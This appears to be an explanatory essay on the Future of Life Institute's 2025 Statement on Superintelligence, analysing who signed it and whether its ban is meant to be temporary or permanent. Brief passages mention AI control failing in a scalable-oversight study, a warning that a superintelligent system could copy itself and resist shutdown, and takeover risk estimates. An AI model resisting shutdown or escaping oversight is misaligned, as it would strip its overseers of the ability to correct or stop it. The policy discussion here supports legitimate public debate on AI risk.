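# The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the choice between a temporary and a permanent ban

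## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a one-sentence public appeal for a ban on building AI that far surpasses humans at thinking. The institute, an American non-profit, released it on 22 October 2025, and about 65,000 people signed it within ten days. They included several founders of modern AI research, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The signatories all asked for a ban, but they did not have to say whether it should ever end, and they disagree about that.

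### The text

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The Statement sets no date or measure for either condition and does not specify who should impose the ban.

In a short preamble, the institute grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but notes that many leading AI companies have also announced the goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program that no grandmaster can beat falls well short of this definition because it excels at only one task, and so does a system that matches a good professional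 at every cognitive task, because it does not outperform the best humans.

The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at most tasks but not the rest would meet the release's definition but not the Statement's. The Statement's wording should take precedence because it is what people signed.

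The preamble does not define a tool, but the release gives a rough idea by describing controllable systems that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same distinction when he told The National (2025) that the big companies want more than powerful tools and are talking about machines "vastly better than humans at everything". This distinction means that someone who wants much more AI in hospitals and laboratories can support the ban without contradiction, and several signatories said in their comments that they want this.

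The institute's worries behind the appeal range from people losing their economic usefulness and power, to losses of freedom, dignity and control, to national security risks and possibly human extinction. A signatory needs to share only one of these. The institute's stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Common knowledge of this opposition would let an official or researcher with private doubts see that others share them.

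### The organiser and the date

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and has just over 35 staff in the United States and Europe. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, is its executive director. The institute regularly publishes open letters. *FLI Open Letters* lists them back to 2015, including appeals on autonomous weapons and on a United Nations ban on nuclear arms.

The institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) came out in the early hours of that day, other news agencies followed the same day, and the institute's newsletter gives the same date. The institute also published an opinion poll of American adults on the subject that day. Its website also shows two incorrect launch dates. The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, when the institute republished it, and one of the site's lists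 of open letters gives 22 September 2025.

### How many people signed

The Future of Life Institute had gathered its prominent signatories beforehand. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) put them at more than 700 on the morning of the launch, and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, drawing on the Financial Times, at more than 800. The public then joined in quickly, and the institute was advertising over 15,000 signatures by the end of the day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, counted 32,214 when he wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* soon afterwards, and the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, reported over 50,000. The institute's own newsletter of 1 November was headlined *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*,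 but its body text gives the figure as "almost 65,000".

Growth nearly stopped after the first ten days. On 26 July 2026 the Statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine tenths of the total had come in those ten days. The next nine months added some 6,400 names, many of which may have arrived in one batch from Ekō.

On its general page of open letters, the Future of Life Institute credits the Statement with 134,015 signatures, and it does not explain why this is so much higher than the other total of about 71,000. The page showed the same figure in February and June 2026, which suggests that it was entered once and not updated. The lower total is safer, and it also fits better with another account from the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),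 a paper from that November which sketches a treaty to carry out such a ban, refers to "tens of thousands" of signatories.

For the names it marks as verified, the institute either dealt with the person directly or found a public declaration that they had signed. It puts the other names through an email check, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review them. This process is reasonable for a petition, and it makes the well-known names the most reliable part of the list. The Statement's claim to broad support depends on those names.

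### Who signed

The official page lists the AI researchers first. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the work on neural networks that led to present-day AI, and Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also signed. According to the institute's newsletter, so did researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so some signatories asked for a ban on what their own employers are trying to build. The list included five Nobel laureates at the launch and eight by the end of the month.

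Religious figures form a group that earlier appeals about AI had mostly lacked. Paolo Benanti advises the Pope on AI. Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim are American evangelical leaders, and Moore was also among Donald Trump's early supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

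Signatories from the populist right included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) named them first. Their position was at odds with that of the administration they tend to support. Transformer noted that the director of the White House science office had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering a week earlier.

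Democrats who signed include Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; former congressman Joe Crowley; and Don Beyer, who serves in the House of Representatives. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. The institute counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, among the signatories.

Rice is also one of the former security officials who signed. The most senior is Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council, also signed. Their signatures are useful because people could easily read the statement as asking one country to hold back while its rivals press on.

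The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musicians will.i.am and Kate Bush, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed, and these artists and celebrities drew most of the headlines. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson signed too.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a blog post that reproduces a summary from the newsletter The Rundown AI, noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta were missing, though it named one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, among the signatories. The post is a weak source, but it is consistent with the institute's release, which names many celebrities and no chief executive of a leading laboratory.

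### The two statements of 2023

Some of those executives had signed an earlier appeal. Two went round in the spring of 2023, and the 2025 text borrows from both.

The Future of Life Institute published the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. In the letter's central passage, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or for companies to withdraw products already on sale. The letter collected 31,810 signatures,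 including those of Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Elon Musk.

No pause followed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley had not heeded the 2023 letter. The length of the proposed pause had drawn objections from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, thought six months was far too short and the letter should have asked for an indefinite pause. The blogger thezvi, who declined to sign but was glad at the time that the letter existed, now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He writes that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, as if all such people had wanted to stop everything in 2023.

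The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came at the end of May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories said that the world should treat reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The appeal did not propose a law, a pause or any other measure. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

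The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement kept the one-sentence form of the extinction statement and reused some wording from its preamble, including the phrase about common knowledge, but added a demand for action. That demand is probably a large part of why the chief executives did not sign. A company can agree that a risk deserves priority and carry on as before, but it can hardly endorse a ban on its declared goal.

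The 2023 pause letter would have stopped the next generation of ordinary models, which companies were about to train. The 2025 Statement concerns a kind of system that did not yet exist. thezvi reads it as leaving ordinary AI development alone, at least for the next few years, though critics dispute that reading.

The other change is in how the halt ends. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, so anyone could work out the earliest date it would end. The 2025 Statement sets no length of time. Its prohibition stays until scientists broadly agree and the public is strongly in favour, which could take ten years or a hundred, or never happen.

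### "Not yet" and "never"

Observers described the statement in different terms. AFP's headline said the signatories urged an "end" to the quest for superintelligence, while Bloomberg wrote of a ban until the technology can be deployed safely. Reuters described a ban "until the public demands it", a stronger condition than the statement's public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety called the proposal a moratorium, the usual word for a temporary halt, but Russell said in the press release that it was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense".

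The signatories' comments differ in the same way. In that release, Bengio describes what must happen to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far".

People who hold the "not yet" position want governments to ban superintelligence until stated requirements are met, while those who hold the "never" position want a permanent ban, even if engineers could make superintelligence safe.

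Supporters of a temporary ban and supporters of a permanent one both signed. Leaving open whether the ban ever ends may strengthen their coalition, or it may split them later, when somebody claims that the two conditions for lifting the ban have been met. Campaigners against nuclear weapons, whaling, the death penalty and slavery have each had to face a version of this question.

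## What the sentence commits a signatory to

The Statement sets the earliest point at which a ban on superintelligence may end, but no latest point. Someone who wants the ban to end as soon as that point arrives can honestly sign, and so can someone who wants it to last forever.

### The sentence in symbols

Suppose that governments have imposed the ban. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) stand for the first moment at which there is both broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Let T stand for the moment at which governments lift the ban. Either moment may never come, and in that case its value is infinite. The Statement's demand is then a single inequality:

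T ≥ τ

The "not yet" position is that T should equal τ, give or take the months a parliament needs to change the law. The "never" position is that T should be infinite. Both satisfy the inequality, because infinity is at least as large as any value of τ. Similarly, a resident who wants a speed limit of 20 miles an hour can honestly sign a petition for a limit of no more than 30.

The inequality excludes anyone who would accept a T smaller than τ, such as a person who would let a laboratory go ahead once its engineers were content, whatever the public thought. One signatory who may come close to this is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. In a comment that appears in *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that progress "shouldn't be subjected to a public veto"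 and that leaders may have to act boldly without public buy-in. If acting boldly could include building superintelligence, Soares signed a stricter condition than he believes in. But he may only have meant that leaders should stop the race without waiting for public approval.

The temporary and permanent positions differ in practice only once both conditions for lifting the ban are met. Until then, a government that keeps the ban in force gives both camps what they asked for. If the conditions are never both met, the ban never ends under either position.

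Computer scientists have a notation for demands of this kind. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must be true at which times, and it has two versions of "until". In the ordinary version, as *LeanLTL* (2025) defines it, "p until q" means that p holds at least until q does, and that q does eventually happen. "Weak until" drops the guarantee that q will happen. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) defines it as "either p until q, or p for ever". Written this way, with W for weak until, U for ordinary until and G for "always", the Statement's demand is:

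ban W (consensus and buy-in) = [ban U (consensus and buy-in)] or G ban

The last term covers a future in which the conditions never hold. Both versions of "until" allow p to continue after q begins, so a ban that continued after τ would also satisfy the formula.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is a requirement without which something cannot happen or is not allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, without which there would be no human life. A sufficient condition is enough by itself. A condition can also be both, as being born within the sound of Bow Bells is for being a Cockney under the traditional definition.

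Several necessary conditions may not be enough together. A person with water and oxygen but no food will starve. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) treats such cases separately, as necessary conditions that are not jointly sufficient.

The Statement requires consensus and buy-in before the ban is lifted, but it does not require lifting the ban once both exist. That would take a further clause, such as "and lifted once there is". Supporters of a temporary ban tend to read such a clause into the text, unlike supporters of a permanent one.

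### Three ways to want a permanent ban and still sign

Some people who want a permanent ban expect that the conditions will never be met. In the press release, Stephen Fry described superintelligence as "by definition" a power that people "could neither understand nor control". If he is right, scientists could never correctly agree that it will be built controllably. A critic of the Statement, commenting on thezvi's post, thought the public would be the obstacle. The critic doubted that any technology from fire to cellphones had ever met both conditions, and expected them to hold AI back "more or less forever".

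A person who signs for this reason is making a prediction that could fail even if superintelligence is uncontrollable, because scientists can agree on something false. Soares made this point in his comment by comparing a scientific consensus on superintelligence to one among alchemists in the year 1100 about a potion of immortality.

Others think that consensus and buy-in are necessary but not sufficient. One signatory, Tsvi, whose comment appears in the same LessWrong post, hesitated because the text "sounds like it would be ok" to build superhuman AI with some consensus and buy-in. Tsvi thinks building it would be too dangerous even in many of those cases, but signed because "I technically agree with the statement as worded".

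A person can also sign intending never to contribute to public support for superintelligence. Every signatory is a member of some public, and the Statement does not say on what grounds anyone should form an opinion. A signatory can vote against superintelligence at every opportunity and campaign for others to do the same. If enough people do this, τ never arrives. A citizen who accepts that a design is safe can still honestly oppose it, but a researcher who believes it is safe would have to misreport that belief to hold back scientific consensus.

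### An example from 2040

If, in 2040, 85% of AI researchers called a particular design for superintelligence safe and 65% of the public agreed that a laboratory should build it, four hypothetical people who signed in 2025 would have to decide what to ask for. A doctor signed because she wanted superintelligence for medicine, but only once it was safe. An engineer signed because he was sure nobody would ever learn to control it. A priest thinks it wrong to build a mind greater than the human one, safe or not. A trade unionist expects superintelligence to leave workers powerless and always meant to vote against it.

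The doctor can say that both conditions are met and ask governments to lift the ban. But if she thinks 65% is too low to count as "strong" buy-in, her signature commits her to supporting the ban for now, however much she wants the medicine.

She could also question the 85%. The Statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and a safe design does not guarantee that every laboratory will use it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed, paraphrased this condition in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* as consensus that superintelligence "can be developed safely". The researchers' verdict on the design would nearly settle the matter under Browne's wording, but the Statement's wording still lets the doctor ask who will inspect the laboratories and what will happen to one that builds a different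 design.

The engineer's prediction now looks wrong. He can side with the 15% of researchers who disagree and argue that the consensus is not broad. If he concedes that it is broad, his signature still does not oblige him to support lifting the ban, but he will need a new reason to oppose lifting it.

The priest can accept both figures and still demand a ban. In 2025 he agreed only that the ban should not end before this point, so he has not broken his word, though the doctor may feel that he misled her.

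The trade unionist belongs to the 35% and can try to enlarge it. If he succeeds and support falls to 45% before governments lift the ban, it is unclear what the sentence requires. Read strictly as T ≥ τ, it is satisfied once both conditions have held at some moment, even if one has since failed. A more natural reading is that both must hold on the day governments lift the ban, and the trade unionist would certainly insist on that.

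None of the four could have asked governments to lift the ban in, say, 2032, while researchers were evenly divided and most of the public was opposed.

### Other wordings the institute could have chosen

Small changes to the sentence would have changed who could sign it. The table compares the Statement with four invented variants, as if each ban had begun in 2025.

| Wording | What it requires | Who could sign | Result in the imagined 2040 |
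|---|---|---|---|
| "not lifted before" both conditions hold (the Statement) | T ≥ τ | Both camps | Governments may lift the ban or keep it |
| "until" both conditions hold | T ≥ τ, with a strong hint that T = τ | Both camps, though "never" supporters would have some explaining to do | Most people expect governments to lift the ban |
| "for ten years" | T = 2035 | Neither camp comfortably | The ban ended five years ago, whether or not anyone had made superintelligence safe |
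| "permanently" | T is infinite | "Never" supporters only | The ban stays |
| "ending automatically when" both conditions hold | T = τ | "Not yet" supporters, and "never" supporters who think τ will not arrive | The ban has ended, if both conditions do hold |

The automatic clause would have divided the four people in the example. The doctor could sign it gladly. So could the engineer, who was sure in 2025 that the conditions would never be met, and the trade unionist, who planned to prevent them from being met. The priest could not sign, because the clause makes consensus and buy-in sufficient to lift the ban. The clause would also shift the whole dispute to who decides whether the conditions have been met.

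Anyone can check when a ten-year ban ends, but the date has nothing to do with safety. A supporter of either camp might still accept "for at least ten years", which is closer in form to the 2023 pause letter, with its minimum of six months.

No law can guarantee that a ban lasts "permanently", because a later parliament can repeal it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, another LessWrong post, makes this argument in defense of a different one-sentence appeal, which called for a ban without a clause for lifting it. Some researchers had declined to sign that appeal because they would not support a permanent ban, and others because it included no mechanism for ending one. The post replies that any ban can be overturned. The aim was a ban at least as hard to reverse as those on human cloning or on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The post adds that the default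 way to end any ban is an actual scientific consensus together with grassroots support for lifting it.

That default is very close to the Statement's two conditions, so in practice a plain ban and the Statement's conditional one might end in much the same way. The lifting clause matters mostly because it affects who is willing to sign. One commenter on the post suggested getting the same effect with Lucius Bushnaq's phrase "some form of global ban or pause", which allows for a pause without an end date and for a ban that turns out to be temporary.

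### Why "until" sounds like a promise

The most important variant is "until", because people keep using it to paraphrase the Statement. Hardin's press release for the institute describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". Bloomberg and Browne used the word too.

Listeners usually take "a ban until there is consensus" to mean that the ban will end. *Prepositions and Perpetual Virginity* (Wright 2025) explains such inferences with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that hearers assume a speaker gives as much information as the occasion requires. Someone who says he ran until he noticed the fire would have had little reason to mention the fire if he had kept running. Likewise, a person who calls for a ban until there is consensus seems to be saying when the ban should end.

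The speaker can sometimes take the suggestion back. In an example from *Until's Janus head* (Zeijlstra and Iatridou, 2019), a speaker can say "She was working until 5pm" and add that they don't know what happened after five. The suggestion is much firmer when "until" follows a negative and a verb for a single event, such as leaving or arriving. In an example from *Liminal Until* (Condoravdi and Francez, 2018), it makes sense to say that a lake was warm until early September and then stayed warm until December, but not that it didn't get warm until early August and didn't get warm even then.

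Lifting a ban is a single event, so this bears directly on the Statement. Compare two reports written in 2050:

- "They did not lift the ban until 2040, and they did not lift it then either" contradicts itself.
- "They did not lift the ban before 2040, and they have not lifted it since" is perfectly good English.

The linguist Lauri Karttunen argues, and Condoravdi and Francez largely agree, that "not until" means the same as "not before" about timing but also presupposes that the event happens. "Before" can introduce an event that never happens, as in "the composer died before she finished the symphony". The linguists' examples mostly report past events, whereas the Statement makes a demand, so the rule may not carry over exactly. Even so, a supporter of a permanent ban would have found "not lifted until there is" much harder to sign than "not lifted before there is".

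Jon Wolfsthal used "until and unless" in a comment for the press release. Adding "unless" removes most of the promise that the ban will end, because it allows that developers may never know their systems are under control.

A related habit affects sentences with "if". Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, discusses an example from the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky: "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Listeners tend to hear "only if you mow the lawn". Evcen, Bale and Barner note that this depends on what else the listener has in mind, such as other chores that might earn the same money. With the Statement, people make the reverse inference, hearing "if" as well in a sentence that means "only if". A child makes the same inference when told that there is no pudding before the greens are gone, and concludes that there will be pudding once they are.

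Readers have long argued over what "until" implies. In Matthew's gospel, Joseph did not have relations with Mary until she had borne a son, and Christians disagree about whether this means he did later. Wright concludes from the Greek that it does.

People can read an end date into a ban that has none, as they have with the treaty rules on mining in Antarctica. The 1991 protocol prohibits mining with no time limit, but the procedure for amending the ban changes after 2048. Many people have misread this as a 50-year ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The misunderstanding spread so far that the treaty parties adopted a resolution noting that the protocol does not expire in 2048, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* reports. The protocol also has its own condition for lifting the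 ban, which CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* explains is that a binding legal regime for mining must first be in force. Even then, the parties would have to go through the amendment procedure.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer reported that this total combines the 30% who thought it should never be developed with the 34% who thought it should be developed only after such proof. Adding the two groups is valid because both oppose building it before it is safe. But a reader who takes "until" to mean that development should eventually go ahead will conclude that nearly two thirds of Americans would accept superintelligence once it is safe, when only about a third chose that answer.

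### A ban, a pause or neither

Three signatories described the statement in ways that are hard to reconcile. Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and wrote that it simply proposed to require adequate safety measures. Mary-Anne Williams, who holds a chair in innovation at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Conversation that it was "not a call for a temporary pause" but a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Albert Wenger, who funds research on AI and on climate change, wrote in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* that it "calls for a pause".

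As Russell describes it, the Statement is something like a licensing rule, under which a company may build superintelligence once it has shown that its safety measures work. This description matches the first condition fairly well but omits the second, public support, which a company could lack even after taking every adequate precaution. It also fits poorly with the word "prohibition" in the text Russell signed. Unlike the usual moratorium, this prohibition has no end date.

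Wenger signed to gain time. He had held off from earlier appeals for a pause because he hoped laboratories would make more progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and he signed when he concluded that capabilities had advanced too far ahead of it. He hopes for a pause, but the text would equally allow a permanent halt. Fortune similarly assumed the halt would be temporary when its news report referred to a moratorium.

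Williams is right that the Statement differs from the 2023 letter. The Statement clearly calls for banning superintelligence now, but it is not clear about how long the ban should last, and Williams added the word "global". *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, her article for her university's business school, describes the same text as a prohibition "until" there is consensus on how to build superintelligence safely and with democratic oversight, and urges readers to "pause, reflect, and govern wisely". So even one careful signatory used both descriptions, perhaps without seeing any conflict.

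The institute lets signatories attach a comment of up to 600 characters, and *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* encouraged people to add one. The post told readers they could sign whatever their "camp", and offered a model comment for anyone who thought never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. Such a comment shows where its writer stands in a way the shared sentence does not, but most of the 71,000 signatures count only towards the total.

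### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence does not name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold. In the 2040 example, the doctor and the trade unionist could look at the same 65% and reach opposite conclusions, with no designated judge to settle the disagreement.

The statement also does not mention any country. If the ban were a set of national laws, each country might have its own τ, and one government could lift its ban because its citizens were in favour while people in neighbouring countries were still opposed. If the ban were a treaty, someone would have to decide whether buy-in meant a majority of the world's people or a majority in every member state. The text is compatible both with Browne's proposal that Britain prohibit superintelligence on its own soil first and then build a coalition of states, and with Williams's reading of it as a call for a global ban.

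The sentence also doesn't cover what happens after governments lift the ban. Suppose they lift it in 2041, and two years later an experiment exposes a flaw in the approved design and the scientific consensus collapses. Because the sentence set a condition only for lifting the ban, a signatory could call for a new ban or oppose one without breaking any promise made in 2025. With most products, a government could restore the ban and order a recall. But Browne warns that a superintelligent system could copy itself and resist being shut down. If he is right, a ban restored in 2043 might come too late.

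## Signatories who expect the ban to end

Several of the best-known signatories want people to build superintelligence one day. They signed because they think anyone who builds it soon will probably lose control of it, and they expect the ban to end once that is no longer true. Yoshua Bengio, Nate Soares and the blogger thezvi clearly hold this view, and Max Tegmark, whose institute published the Statement, mostly does.

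### What they are waiting for

In a comment for Hardin's press release, Bengio says that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through faulty goals or misuse, and the public must get a much stronger say. These are roughly the Statement's two conditions, and Bengio treats them as tasks to complete.

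Bengio is working on the first condition himself. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. After his research at LawZero, an organisation he helped create, he is now "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. His approach, which he calls "Scientist AI", is a system that explains and predicts things without pursuing aims of its own. One researcher's confidence is far from broad consensus, and a criminal could still misuse an AI that had no hidden goals. But Bengio evidently thinks scientists can make real progress towards the first condition.

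thezvi reads the Statement as forbidding any project with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence "under anything like present conditions", until its developers make a strong case that going ahead is wise. He would let them proceed once the risk of everyone dying, or of people losing control over the future, was very low, though not zero. He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. Developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, he thinks, because there are also "big costs to not building it".

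That is a looser standard than Bengio's, if Bengio meant "fundamentally incapable" literally. A design with an estimated one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe might satisfy thezvi and not Bengio, so two people who both say "not yet" could disagree about when the ban should end.

Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a complete halt to AI development until researchers have solved alignment. Its draft treaty would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Soares told The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that people could keep self-driving cars, AI for medical research and even chatbots. He wants to shut down "superintelligence that no one understands", which leaves room for building one that someone understands.

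Albert Wenger signed the Statement to gain time. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, he describes funding research on building good values into a model from the first stage of its training, as well as a basic income pilot. He hopes for a future of "high automation and human thriving" and wants such projects to mature before AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. Neither of the Statement's conditions for lifting the ban requires society to have prepared for automation, so the ban could end sooner than he wants.

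### The comparison with drug approval

Tegmark explained his version of "not yet" most fully in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes the Statement.

Tegmark wants governments to treat superintelligence as they treat medicines. A drug company has to run trials, measure the benefits and side effects, and submit the results to experts with no money at stake, who decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms. For AI, the law would list outcomes that society will not accept, such as a system overthrowing the US government or teaching terrorists to make biological weapons. A company would have to show, by whatever method it chose, that its system was very unlikely to cause them. Tegmark thinks such a law would not need to define superintelligence.

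He used thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, to explain why the duty should be a general one. A rule against medicines that cause missing limbs would do nothing about the next drug, which might damage the kidneys instead. (Tegmark told the story as an American disaster. In fact the US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA, had held the drug back, and most of the victims were in Europe, which makes it a better example for his case.)

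Ball preferred to let companies release new technology, have the courts deal with any harm, and base standards on experience. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for fire and cars, but he thought it would fail for hydrogen bombs and superintelligence, where one mistake is too many. He also expected approval rules to shift companies' spending toward safety. He estimated that the leading AI companies put about 1% of their spending into safety. Drug companies put in far more, he argued, because they earn nothing from a medicine until it is approved.

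According to Tegmark, no company could pass today. He and three students had studied a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which people use AI systems to supervise slightly more capable ones, and so on. He said that control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. But he also said that if people could build superintelligence "safely in 20 years", they would be much better off using controllable tools until then, which suggests that he does not want a permanent ban.

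### Whether "prohibition" is the right word

Ball asked Tegmark whether he was now proposing a licensing regime instead of a ban. Tegmark replied that his idea was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech", which amounts to a yes. He gives a better answer in a LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, where he writes that the FDA's rules "can be viewed as a strict ban" on releasing medicines that have not passed trials and received independent approval.

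As long as no company can show that it would keep control of a superintelligence, a licensing rule has the same effect as a ban. Driving without a licence is illegal, so if nobody could pass the driving test, nobody could legally drive.

The comparison with medicines still fits the Statement poorly. A drug company may develop a medicine and test it on volunteers before it has approval to sell it, whereas the Statement prohibits development itself. Tegmark's comparison with nuclear reactors is closer. He said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor.

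Drug approval doesn't require public buy-in either, and a company whose drug meets the standard can normally expect to sell it. Under the Statement, meeting the standard is necessary for lifting the ban but doesn't guarantee that it will be lifted.

At the end of the debate Ball complained, with some justification, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. Tegmark defended its loose wording by calling the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He expected experts to settle the details after the public had agreed on the principle, as happened with laws against child pornography.

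Tegmark also leaves some doubt about his own position. He notes in his LessWrong post that it is still controversial whether anyone can build a superintelligence that meets such standards. In his closing statement, he hoped that people would remain in charge and "keep AI as a tool", and he asked why humanity should throw away its hard-won power by building something that takes over. Someone who heard only that statement could easily think he supported a permanent ban.

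### Compromise in the drafting

Soares signed the statement, though he would have written it differently. According to thezvi's summary, Soares wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for quarrels between groups that are nearly alike. thezvi gives the same reason for signing. Soares's differences with the statement aren't all that small, since he objects to giving the public a veto and MIRI's own demand has only one condition. But neither difference affects what he wants governments to do now.

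The lifting clause may have been a concession. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, imagined that the drafters had included it as a "conciliatory/compromise/nuance clause" to attract people like Ball. thezvi expected most readers to see it that way too. It had the opposite effect on Ball, who said he would have kept quiet about a plain "never". Kokotajlo was guessing at the drafters' intentions, but the clause does take up twenty of the thirty words in the Future of Life Institute's sentence.

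The LessWrong post defending a different, plainer ban appeal illustrates some of the difficulty of drafting such statements. The appeal's organisers had privately sent a finished sentence to AI safety researchers, nearly all of whom would have preferred their own wording. But any change would have meant going back to everyone who had already signed.

One commenter thought the organisers should have asked the main researchers what they would be willing to sign before writing the text, as the commenter believed the Center for AI Safety had done with its 2023 sentence on extinction. Another commenter, who had been quietly sharing the Statement on Superintelligence before its launch, had the impression that it already had some of its major signatories by then. This is weak evidence, but if the impression is right, prominent people with different hopes for the ban had a chance to object to the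 wording while the institute could still change it.

### What a permanent ban would cost them

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI*, Soares and his co-author Yudkowsky write that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and they call the choice between "now" and "never" a false one. They accept that superintelligence could bring cures for cancer and the diseases of ageing much sooner, so delay would in principle mean more deaths. But they argue that a superintelligence built now would kill the same patients, along with everyone else. During the delay, they would speed up gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI. They also recommend preserving the brains of the dying in the hope of reviving them later, which is far more speculative because nobody has ever revived a preserved person.

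The signatory who wrote *The perpetual technological cage* also expects superintelligence to bring benefits, and signed because only a global consensus would ensure that everyone shared in them.

How long should someone with these hopes be willing to wait? A rough calculation helps. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, which is very generous, and that a failed one would kill everybody. Let r be the amount by which waiting reduces the risk of failure. Then a delay of D years saves more lives than it costs if:

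r × 8.2 billion > D × 60 million

So D should be less than about 137 × r years, which means that each percentage point of risk removed justifies about 16 months of waiting. The 20-year wait that Tegmark mentioned would be justified if it cut the risk by 15 points. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence without regulation at over 90%. If losing control meant that everyone died, and waiting removed the whole risk, that would justify a delay of more than 120 years. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, which would justify a delay of about five days.

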